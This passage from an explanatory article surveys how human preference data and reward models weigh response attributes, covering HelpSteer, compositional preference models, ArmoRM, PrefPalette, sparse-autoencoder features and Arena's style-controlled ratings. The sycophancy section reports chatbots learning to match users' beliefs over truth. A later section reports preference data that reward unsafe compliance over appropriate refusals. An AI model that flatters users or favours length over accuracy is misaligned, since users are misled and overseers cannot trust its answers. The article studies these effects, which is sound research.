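| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Correctness alone now explains 89% of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues think it matters more than before because nearly all the newer responses were coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average), so their helpfulness depended mainly on accuracy. That may be part of the reason, but averaging the ratings of three annotators who agree, and dropping responses on which they don't, would raise the correlation even if people's priorities had stayed the same.

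First-round agreement gives a rough idea of how much the correlations depend on the same person giving both scores. If we read kappa as a correlation, one annotator's helpfulness score explained about 22% of the variance in another's for the same response. In the first HelpSteer dataset, an annotator's correctness score explained 73% of the variance in that annotator's own helpfulness score. The figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very large. A person's attribute scores seem to depend a good deal on that person's own opinion of the response.

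"Correctness" in HelpSteer includes completeness, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines give a response 0 for correctness if it is completely irrelevant to the prompt. A response that leaves out half of what the user asked for therefore loses points on both correctness and helpfulness, even if every statement in it is true. This broad definition may help explain why Hosking and colleagues found only a small weight on factual errors, which seems to contradict the results above.

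Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that it influenced annotators less than in the first dataset. A correlation near zero can also arise when extra words help on some prompts and hurt on others. One example in the guidelines asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Both answers get 4 for correctness and coherence. If the prompt asked for an explanation, a few extra words probably wouldn't lower the helpfulness rating by a point. A single weight on verbosity averages over these different effects.

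### Turning five scores into one reward

Wang and colleagues used the ratings to train reward models that predict all five scores. Each consists of a language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, and training minimises the squared gap between those numbers and the human ratings. To rank responses, the researchers then needed a single number. For the model based on Llama 3 70B, they used

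reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

For a larger model with 340 billion parameters, the weights were 0.74 on correctness, 0.46 on coherence, 0.47 on complexity and −0.33 on verbosity. The published list has "0, 3" where the weight on helpfulness should be, presumably a misprint for 0.3.

With the guideline scores for the yes-or-no question, the first formula gives "No" 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7. Helpfulness accounts for 0.65 of the 0.9 difference. The remaining 0.25 comes from the full sentence losing 0.8 for verbosity and gaining 0.55 for its slightly more complex language.

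The researchers chose these weights by searching for the ones that gave the best results on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one response counts as better. They did not fit the weights to anyone's overall judgments by regression. The negative weight on verbosity therefore means that, when the model's other four scores are equal, the less wordy response is more often the one counted as better in RewardBench. It is not evidence that the HelpSteer2 annotators disliked wordiness. The model's reported accuracy (88.8% for the 70B model) is probably a little too high because the researchers measured it on the same pairs they used to choose the weights.

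The weights are also poorly determined. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 and have nearly the same spread, so swapping their weights gives a sum of the two that correlates with the original at 0.999. This is the flat maximum that Dawes described, and it means we can't conclude that correctness matters more because its weight is 0.8 and helpfulness's is 0.65. When Wang and colleagues used the reward to train chatbots, they dropped complexity and verbosity and kept only the first three terms, saying that this sum best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench prompts. They had chosen both formulas on the same benchmark, so the last two terms probably made little difference.

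There is a further oddity in the formula. Helpfulness is the overall rating, and correctness is the main thing that predicts it, so the reward counts correctness twice. In the human ratings, helpfulness rises by about 0.94 points for each point of correctness. A response that is one point more correct therefore gains about 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.94 = 1.4 points of reward, rather than the 0.8 that the formula suggests. (The developers of ArmoRM, another reward model that predicts several scores, had their model learn how to mix them.)

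### The choice between two responses

The annotators had also compared the two responses in each pair, and NVIDIA released these preferences in October 2024. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. After scoring both responses on the five attributes, each annotator said which one was better, and whether it was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Ties were not allowed, although an annotator could say that neither response was valid. Each annotator then wrote a reason for the preference.

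The researchers kept the three closest choices for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three choices were more than two points apart. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three span four points. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators was 0.489 in the raw choices, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 at the end.

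Most of that increase comes from the filtering, since discarding the choices that disagree will raise agreement in any dataset. The filtering does help with training, as putting the contested 10% back lowered a reward model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7. But it is a problem for studying how people weigh attributes, because annotators are most likely to split when two responses are equally correct and differ in tone or length, or when one is more accurate and the other clearer. A weighted sum fitted to the 7,118 pairs would probably fit better than one fitted to all the pairs, and it would understate the importance of the attributes that people disagree about. For the same reason, 0.489 is a better guide than 0.878 to how well any model could predict a new annotator's choice.

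The size and direction of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. The same people gave both judgments in one sitting, so some of this agreement comes from people being consistent with their own recent answers. They preferred the second response they saw in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second response also had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the order may have influenced both judgments.

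Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the scale, since two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still better. The guidelines for choosing suggest another explanation, because they rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, with the shorter response preferred if everything else is tied. Formatting is not one of the five rated attributes, so a preference for the better-formatted response might not show up in any of the ratings.

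A weighted sum of scores can describe an annotator who follows this strict order of priorities exactly, provided the scales have few steps. With four criteria scored from 0 to 4 and weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1, a one-point lead on the first criterion adds 125 to the total, more than the largest possible deficit on the other three, which is 4 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 124. The weights would reflect NVIDIA's instructions, however, and need not resemble the priorities of people who had never seen them. The guidelines also fix the strength of some preferences. Annotators should choose "much better" if only one response is correct, and may choose "slightly better" only if the responses do not differ in correctness or instruction following.

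### Is helpfulness an attribute?

HelpSteer is more accurately described as having four attributes and two versions of the overall judgment, a helpfulness rating and a direct choice between responses. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", the 2023 regression uses it as the outcome variable, and it correlates at 0.90 with the choice. Helpfulness is still listed with the other four ratings, and the reward formula treats it as another attribute.

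Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, one on all five attribute ratings and one on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The five-attribute model scored 92.4, even though the researchers chose its attribute weights by testing every combination from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on RewardBench itself. There were about four million combinations, including some that ignored everything except helpfulness. The 0.6-point gap is small, about 18 pairs if every pair counted equally, so it doesn't show that training on the attributes does harm. It also doesn't show that people are indifferent to the attributes, because the overall helpfulness rating already includes whatever the annotators thought of them.

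Some evidence suggests that the labels are not interchangeable. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that match requested scores on each scale, then repeated the training, leaving out one scale at a time. Without the correctness labels, the model's score on MT Bench, in which GPT-4 grades helpfulness out of 10, fell from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop for any scale. Without the helpfulness labels, it fell to 7.17, but the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose slightly from 0.561 to 0.575. The changes are small, but they suggest that helpfulness ratings reflect something besides correctness.

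Annotators' choices also contain information that their helpfulness ratings lack. Wang and colleagues trained their helpfulness-only model further with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". The RewardBench score rose from 93.0 to 93.7 with the annotators' actual choices, but was 92.9 with choices derived from the helpfulness ratings. This fits with the finding that annotators still had a preference in 45.5% of tied pairs.

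### What the written reasons can show

Each annotator also explained the choice in writing, usually in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues looked for the five attributes in 6,618 of these explanations, one for each pair with a usable explanation. They took the 500 most common words, picked out by hand those related to each attribute, and counted the explanations that used each attribute's words. They also asked a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, whether each explanation discussed each attribute.

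| Attribute | Reasons with a keyword | Reasons discussing it, according to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |

The keyword shares add up to 32.0%, so at least 68% of the reasons contain none of the keywords. The researchers attribute this to the word list, which has only six words for helpfulness and 21 for correctness. The language model detected far more mentions, and the attributes ranked somewhat differently, with helpfulness above correctness and coherence above verbosity.

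Counting words can easily miss or misclassify an annotator's reason, as the model reasons in NVIDIA's guidelines show. In one, the annotator explains that both responses "correctly" answer the prompt, but the better one has the preferred "style and formatting" and gives additional "facts". The list contains "correct", "format" and "fact", but not the forms used here, so this reason would not count towards any attribute. In another, the annotator prefers a response for its additional information about renewable energy. This reason would count towards correctness because "information" is on that list, although the annotator was praising the amount of detail.

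Even a perfect count of mentions would give little information about weights. In the first of those reasons, the annotator mentions correctness only to say that the responses did not differ on it. An attribute can also have a large weight but rarely come up, because responses seldom differ on it. For example, refusals had the largest weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression but occurred in 1.9% of outputs. Coherence may be similar here, since most responses scored close to the maximum. A count also leaves out direction, since the keywords for verbosity include both "concise" and "thorough".

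Annotators also may not know or admit what swayed them. The language model found stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9% of the reasons, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the instructions to focus on substance worked. But an annotator with those instructions might still be swayed by a friendly tone and then justify the choice by the response's accuracy. The same doubt applies to the reasons that participants reported in the PRISM dataset.

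### Testing a weight on length directly

A more informative test is to change one attribute and see whether the preference changes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on reward models trained on a larger preference dataset that NVIDIA published that year. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, covering general prompts, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Annotators used the same preference scale and gave a one- or two-sentence reason, without first rating attributes.

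The test uses RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with a wrong one on chat, safety, maths and code prompts. For the chat prompts, the wrong response is a correct one with deliberate errors added, sometimes as small as a single word. Each response has a concise and a wordy version. One reward model was trained on the general, science and code pairs, and another on the multilingual pairs. When both responses were concise, each model preferred the correct one in about 85% of cases. When only the wrong response was wordy, the first model preferred the correct one in 59.8% of cases and the second in 78.3%. Length therefore affected the first model much more, although both groups of annotators used guidelines that NVIDIA had built on the earlier ones, which penalised unnecessary length.

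The code pairs show how much the annotation instructions matter. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on those pairs alone picked the correct solution only 54.8% of the time on the coding problems in the JudgeBench benchmark, where only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%.

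## Attributes scored by machine, with weights fitted to human choices

HelpSteer's annotators scored every attribute by hand. Most preference datasets contain only people's choices, but a researcher can have a language model score the responses and then fit weights to the choices as before. This costs little and separates the scorer from the person who chose, as Hosking and colleagues did with their two groups of crowdworkers. But the machine's scores on different attributes may still be correlated, as human scores are under a halo effect.

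### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built a preference model (another name for a reward model trained on choices) this way in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They sampled 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. SHP contains pairs of replies to Reddit posts. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on thirteen questions, such as whether the reply was specific enough or factually correct, and length was the fourteenth feature.

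Go and colleagues rescaled each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted the usual logistic regression to the choices. D is again the weighted sum of the differences between the two responses, here with fourteen terms. A weight of 0.25 means that a response one standard deviation better on that feature, and equal on the rest, should win 56% of the time. They fitted the weights twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model. Five of the questions ask about a fault but give the best reply a 10, so the table names each feature by its good end. These are the weights for HH-RLHF:

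| Feature | Scores from GPT-3.5 | Scores from Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Easy to read, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
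| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers the user's individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

In one of their examples, a user asks what can be created with Java. One answer is a full sentence about applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 scored the sentence higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail, 2.26 on factual correctness and 2.36 on context, and scored the two answers equally on readability. Multiplying these differences by their weights and adding the results gives a D of about 0.93, so on these five features the sentence should be preferred 72% of the time. Factual correctness contributes the most (0.42), even though helpfulness has a larger weight, because the answers differ more on factual correctness than on helpfulness.

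GPT-3.5 scored the answer "Robots" half a standard deviation below average for factual correctness, although people do program robots in Java. The score seems to reflect the answer's poor overall quality. Go and colleagues report that most of the features correlate positively with one another, and they attribute this to similarities between some of them.

The paper also describes the order of the weights as generally consistent between the two scorers, except for a few features. Detail and factual correctness get similar weights, but the rank correlation across all fourteen features is only about 0.27. Both sets of weights were fitted to the same human choices, so the differences must come from the scorers. With Flan-T5's scores, ease of reading gets −0.120 and ease of understanding gets +0.124, which almost cancel. The two questions are nearly the same, so the regression has little basis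 for dividing a weight between them, as with the two injury ratings for the Denver bullets. The negative weight on ease of reading therefore doesn't show that people dislike readable answers.

### How much the separate features add

Go and colleagues report how well their model selects responses, not how often it agrees with held-out human choices. A small version of Flan-T5 wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each preference model picked the one it scored highest. Claude 2 then compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. The table gives the share of these comparisons that the pick won.

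| Preference model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, GPT-3.5 scores | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Weighted sum, Flan-T5 scores | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary model, same training data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary model, much more training data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The ordinary model in the third row is also Flan-T5-XL, trained directly on the text of the responses. The weighted sum clearly beats it on HH-RLHF, but the gap on SHP is within the margin of error. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Claude was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and all four are among the features. No human judged the picks, a limitation that Go and colleagues acknowledge.

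Most of the advantage on HH-RLHF comes from a single helpfulness score rather than from splitting the judgment up. When Go and colleagues kept only that score from Flan-T5, the win rate was 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all fourteen, with standard errors of about three points. Helpfulness, which is close to an overall judgment, therefore accounts for about 12 of the 15 points by which the full model beats the ordinary one. Go and colleagues suspect that their dataset was too small to train an ordinary model well, whereas a prompted model can draw on what it learned before.

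The evidence for the small formula is stronger on stability. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, had one copy pick the best of up to 256 responses, and checked whether the other copy's scores agreed. The weighted sums agreed closely, even when each copy was trained on only about 500 comparisons, while the ordinary models' scores diverged. They also treated a larger reward model's scores as the true preferences and trained each kind of model to imitate its choices. As the number of candidates grew, the true score of the chosen response rose almost in step with its weighted-sum score, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. For the ordinary model, the correlation was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP. A formula with fourteen weights has fewer ways to go wrong than a network with three billion, so it may be the better choice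 for training even where it predicts people's choices no better.

### Matching the user's beliefs

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, do report high accuracy in predicting human choices. They wanted to know whether chatbots learn sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, from people's choices. For each of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they showed GPT-4 the conversation and both responses and asked it 24 questions of the form "which response is more polite?" They scored each answer as +1 or −1, or as 0 if GPT-4 said the two were about the same, and fitted the same kind of weighted sum to these differences.

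The regression was Bayesian: it started with a prior, a distribution of how plausible different weights are before any data, and updated it using the data. Sharma and colleagues used a Laplace prior centred on zero with a scale of 0.01. This prior makes positive and negative weights equally likely and pulls small weights towards zero, much as the Lasso penalty did in Hosking and colleagues' study.

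The questions covered style (concise, structured, friendly, funny, authoritative), substance (truthful, informative, relevant, logically sound) and the relation to the user. Two were about which response agrees better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one for those stated explicitly and the other for those implied. Sharma and colleagues found it hard to separate the effects of these two, so they combined them, leaving 23 features.

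On 1,000 comparisons held out from fitting, the weighted sum of 23 readable features picked the response that the person preferred 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data gets about 72%. The 71.3% figure may be slightly high because the researchers appear to have chosen the scale of the prior on the same held-out comparisons. Even so, the sampling error is about 1.4 points, so there is no clear difference in accuracy between the two.

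Either a weighted sum misses little in these choices, or GPT-4's answers already contain what the sum leaves out. Deciding which response is more relevant, or "more concise and focused", requires considering the request, as does judging the "manner suited to content" attribute. The sum is simple because GPT-4 dealt with these interactions before the regression was fitted.

No single feature changes a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points when the others are equal, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The model reaches 71% by adding many small advantages. If ten features with a weight of 0.1 all favour one response, D is 1 and that response should win 73% of the time.

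Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. The broad pattern held when Sharma and colleagues refitted the model on six subsets of the data, leaving out a different sixth each time, and when they removed features. They conclude that the data "somewhat" favour responses that match the user's views, and also favour truthful ones. The rank of belief-matching is slightly inflated because it combines two features, while the others are single features. The regression can also hold truthfulness fixed only as GPT-4 labelled it. If GPT-4 and the human both missed an error that agreed with the user, the regression would attribute the human's preference for that response to the agreement.

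Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test in the same study, which avoids some of this. They compared responses that confirm a user's misconception with responses that correct it. People and preference models tended to prefer the truthful response but sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic one.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Go and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both use one set of weights for every prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues published in 2024, has weights that vary. It works in two stages. First, it predicts a score for each of several attributes of the response, using a layer trained on datasets with attribute ratings. Then a small network, called a gating network, takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and produces one number per attribute. A function called softmax turns these numbers into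 weights:

gᵢ = e^(eᵢ) / (e^(e₁) + e^(e₂) + … + e^(eₙ))

where eᵢ is the network's number for attribute i. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The reward is g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ, where each r is an attribute score. Researchers train the gating network on ordinary preference pairs, adjusting it until the preferred responses get the higher rewards.

Suppose response A scores one point higher than response B on correctness and two points lower on brevity. If the network outputs 0 and 0 for a request to summarise, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, D is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and B should win 62% of the time. If it outputs 2 and 0 for a request to explain, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, D is about 0.64, and A should win 66% of the time. A model with fixed weights would predict the same result for both requests, because the score differences are the same.

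For any one prompt, the reward is an exact weighted sum of the attribute scores, because the weights depend only on the prompt. It is not additive across prompts, since the effect of an attribute depends on the request. The gating network makes this interaction explicit, so a researcher can see which attributes matter for which prompts. Softmax keeps the weights from being negative, so a change of prompt can reduce an attribute's contribution to almost nothing but cannot make a higher score on that attribute lower the reward.

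Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, let the weights depend on the response too, so their model is not additive even for a single prompt. The data are human-written Reddit comments, and the overall judgment is which of two comments got more net upvotes. Of the 19 attributes, nine describe style, such as humour, politeness and verbosity, and ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as security and tradition.

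To train a scorer for each attribute, Li and colleagues had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite 68,000 comments at five levels of that attribute, keeping the content the same. A small model then learned to tell which of two versions had more of it. The scorers were right at least 98.4% of the time on rewrites they had not seen, but rewrites that one model produced on instruction are probably easier to tell apart than real comments.

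The main model turns the post and comment into a list of numbers, h, and each scorer supplies a list of its own, hᵢ. A small network computes eᵢ from both h and hᵢ, and softmax turns these into weights αᵢ. The score is then

score = w·h + γ × [α₁(w·h₁) + … + α₁₉(w·h₁₉)] + constant

where w is a learned list of weights, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and γ sets how much the attributes count. Making a comment funnier changes h and the humour scorer's list. This changes the weight on humour, and because the weights must add up to 1, it changes the weight on the other 18 attributes as well.

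The first term, w·h, is an ordinary reward model, and the attributes add a correction to it. During training, Li and colleagues drop the correction at random, with a probability that rises to 80%. The trained model can then score a comment without the attribute scorers, using only the ordinary reward model.

The average accuracies over 45 Reddit communities were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simply asked which comment did better | 57.9% |
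| Ordinary reward model | 80.9% |
| The same, plus when the comment was posted | 83.7% |
| Attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 46.6% over GPT-4o, which is a difference of 27 points. The 19 attributes add 1.2 points to the third row, after knowing when a comment appeared had already added 2.8. The fourth row is Li and colleagues' stand-in for ArmoRM. No row uses a fixed set of weights, so the table can't be used to measure how much PrefPalette gains from varying them. The attributes help far more in some communities than in others. In r/humor, the nine style attributes alone raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%.

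The fitted αs also differ between communities in sensible ways. Verbosity ranks highest in r/AskHistorians, where readers expect long, well-researched answers, and sarcasm ranks highest in r/MaliciousCompliance. But an α is always positive, so it measures how much an attribute is used, not whether people like it. To find the direction, Li and colleagues looked at the votes themselves and found that longer comments did slightly better in r/AskHistorians (correlation 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06).

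### Finding the attributes instead of listing them

All these studies start from a list that somebody wrote, and an attribute missing from the list cannot get a weight. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the list. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe its input with a few numbers and to rebuild the input from them. The method has five steps:

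1. Turn each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two differ, but nobody can read it.
2. Train the autoencoder on these differences. It has 32 features, and only about four may be non-zero for any pair. Because it must rebuild each difference from so few numbers, each feature tends to settle on one kind of difference that keeps recurring.
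3. For each feature, show a language model five pairs in which it is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. The answers are phrases such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".
4. Have another model label 300 new pairs using only the phrase, and discard the feature if the labels don't correlate significantly with its actual values.
5. Fit a logistic regression of the human choice on the feature and the difference in length.

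The last step fits a separate regression for each feature, so the reported effects control for length but not for the other 31 features. They are not directly comparable with Sharma and colleagues' effects, which control for every other feature.

To measure predictive power, Movva and colleagues also fitted all the features together. They report AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of response A winning to a pair that A won than to a pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Over seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. They calculate that the features recover 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the embeddings. The embeddings must therefore recover about 80% of the reward model's improvement, so converting the text to embeddings loses a little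 more predictive power than reducing the embeddings to 32 readable features. An earlier abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten such concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

These figures exclude prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, which Movva and colleagues removed because correctness may dominate the choice on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to represent it. Correctness was by far the strongest attribute in HelpSteer, so the 67% would probably be lower on a similar dataset.

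As a check, they had a language model compare the features with reasons that some annotators had written for their choices. It judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, and that 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The second figure shows how easily a loose description matches a short reason.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. They trained it on activations from halfway through Llama 3, with 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. The reward is exactly a weighted sum of these features. For example, a feature that GPT-4o described as relating to calculations and programming has a small positive weight. They report that this model outperforms conventional reward models. An earlier forum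 post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used the technique to find which features raise or lower the reward of a 7-billion-parameter preference model.

An ordinary reward model also ends in a weighted sum, of several thousand internal numbers, so an additive score is not an advance in itself. The autoencoder is useful only if its features mean what their labels say. *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a preference model on features from Google's Gemma 2, shows how loose the labels can be. It reports that four of the ten most prominent features on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, concern the correctness of statements. One is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but the other three are labelled as negation or disagreement, joking and fooling, and concluding or summarising statements.

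### The same feature, rewarded and punished

Movva and colleagues found that the same feature can make a response more likely to be preferred in one dataset and less likely in another. They had a language model label 10,000 response pairs from each dataset for a shared set of features. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage in Chatbot Arena but the largest disadvantage in PRISM, whose participants often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment, where one model wrote four responses to each prompt with deliberately different values.

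If people prefer jokes when reading Reddit but dislike them when asking an assistant for help, the weight on humour changes sign with context. Softmax weights like ArmoRM's are always positive, so they could not represent that reversal with a single humour score. Fitting one weight to the mixed datasets would give an average that is wrong for both, and Movva and colleagues note that developers commonly mix such datasets for training.

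Some weights depend on which prompts people wrote. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The researchers looked at the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model trained on these choices might mark down environmental advice even when a user asks for it.

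Refusals have the same problem. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the choices responsible for the Arena result, which a fitted weight cannot do by itself. In the Arena pairs where the feature was most active, the refusals were mostly appropriate and the winning responses were often unsafe. They reversed the human choice in the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its performance on the other questions did not change measurably.

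The features a study can find also depend on how its responses were made. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses come from one model prompted to vary the values in its responses, and they differ in content. Participants in both datasets received the same instruction for starting conversations, but the datasets support conclusions about different attributes.

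Weights also differ between people. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each Community Alignment annotator who had rated enough conversations, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. The weight on writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points varied most. Paragraphs were the least popular feature in the dataset on average, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer them. With a weight per person, the model is additive for each annotator but not for the group, just as ArmoRM is additive for each prompt. Using up to 16 conversations per person to adjust the weight on paragraphs improved AUC on that person's other conversations by at most 1.1%, compared with one weight for everyone.

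## Separating style from substance in the Chatbot Arena ranking

Sharma, Movva and their colleagues fitted weights to explain people's choices, whereas the operators of Chatbot Arena fit weights so that they can rank chatbots by the content of their responses. They estimate how many votes a response gains by being longer or more heavily formatted, and subtract that gain from each chatbot's rating.

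### From blind votes to ratings

The operators have since renamed the site Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before the site revealed the models' names. The operators then fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, sets this up as a logistic regression with one row per vote and one column per chatbot. Each row has a 1 in the left-hand chatbot's column, a −1 in the right-hand chatbot's column, and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand chatbot won. Each column's coefficient is that chatbot's strength.

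Strengths are in log-odds, and the site reports them on a scale borrowed from chess, where one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. A chatbot with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the time. The operators fix one model's rating to anchor the scale. For example, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 post from when the site was called LMArena, holds an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

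Arena does not count every vote equally when it fits the ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two filters that the operators strengthened in July 2025. One limits repeats of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and the other drops conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. The operators also give more weight to votes on models that appear rarely. For years they let models share a rank when the confidence intervals of their ratings overlapped, so several models are tied in the 2024 figures below.

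### Four style terms

In August 2024 LMSYS added four columns to the regression, one each for the length of the response, the number of headers, the number of bold passages and the number of lists. The last three are elements of Markdown, a simple notation that the site displays as formatted text. For a vote between A and B, the sum D that determines A's chance of winning becomes

D = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

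where each β is a chatbot's strength, each z is the difference between the two responses on one style feature, and each γ is the weight on that feature. LMSYS defines the difference as

z = normalize( (a − b) / (a + b) )

where a and b are the two lengths, or the two counts. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Length is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by a ratio of 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

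The idea came from length-controlled AlpacaEval, an earlier 2024 method by Yann Dubois and colleagues that corrects for the effect of response length when a language model judges the responses. According to LMSYS, the method divides the length difference by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. A response two standard deviations longer scores 0.96 and one three standard deviations longer scores 0.995, so further length adds little to the score. But the method treats a comparison of 500 and 520 tokens the same as one of 20 and 40.

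LMSYS fitted the regression with all four style terms, then with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight, and including it in the regression cuts the weight on lists by almost three-quarters. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so a regression without length attributes votes to lists when length explains them better. The same thing happened with polish in the earlier invented table, where it seemed to add 1.8 points until the model included correctness.

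### The size of the length effect

With a length weight of 0.249, a response one unit longer than its rival should win 56% of the time instead of 50%, all else equal. On the rating scale, that is 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points. Lists add about 5 points per unit, headers 4 and bold text 3.

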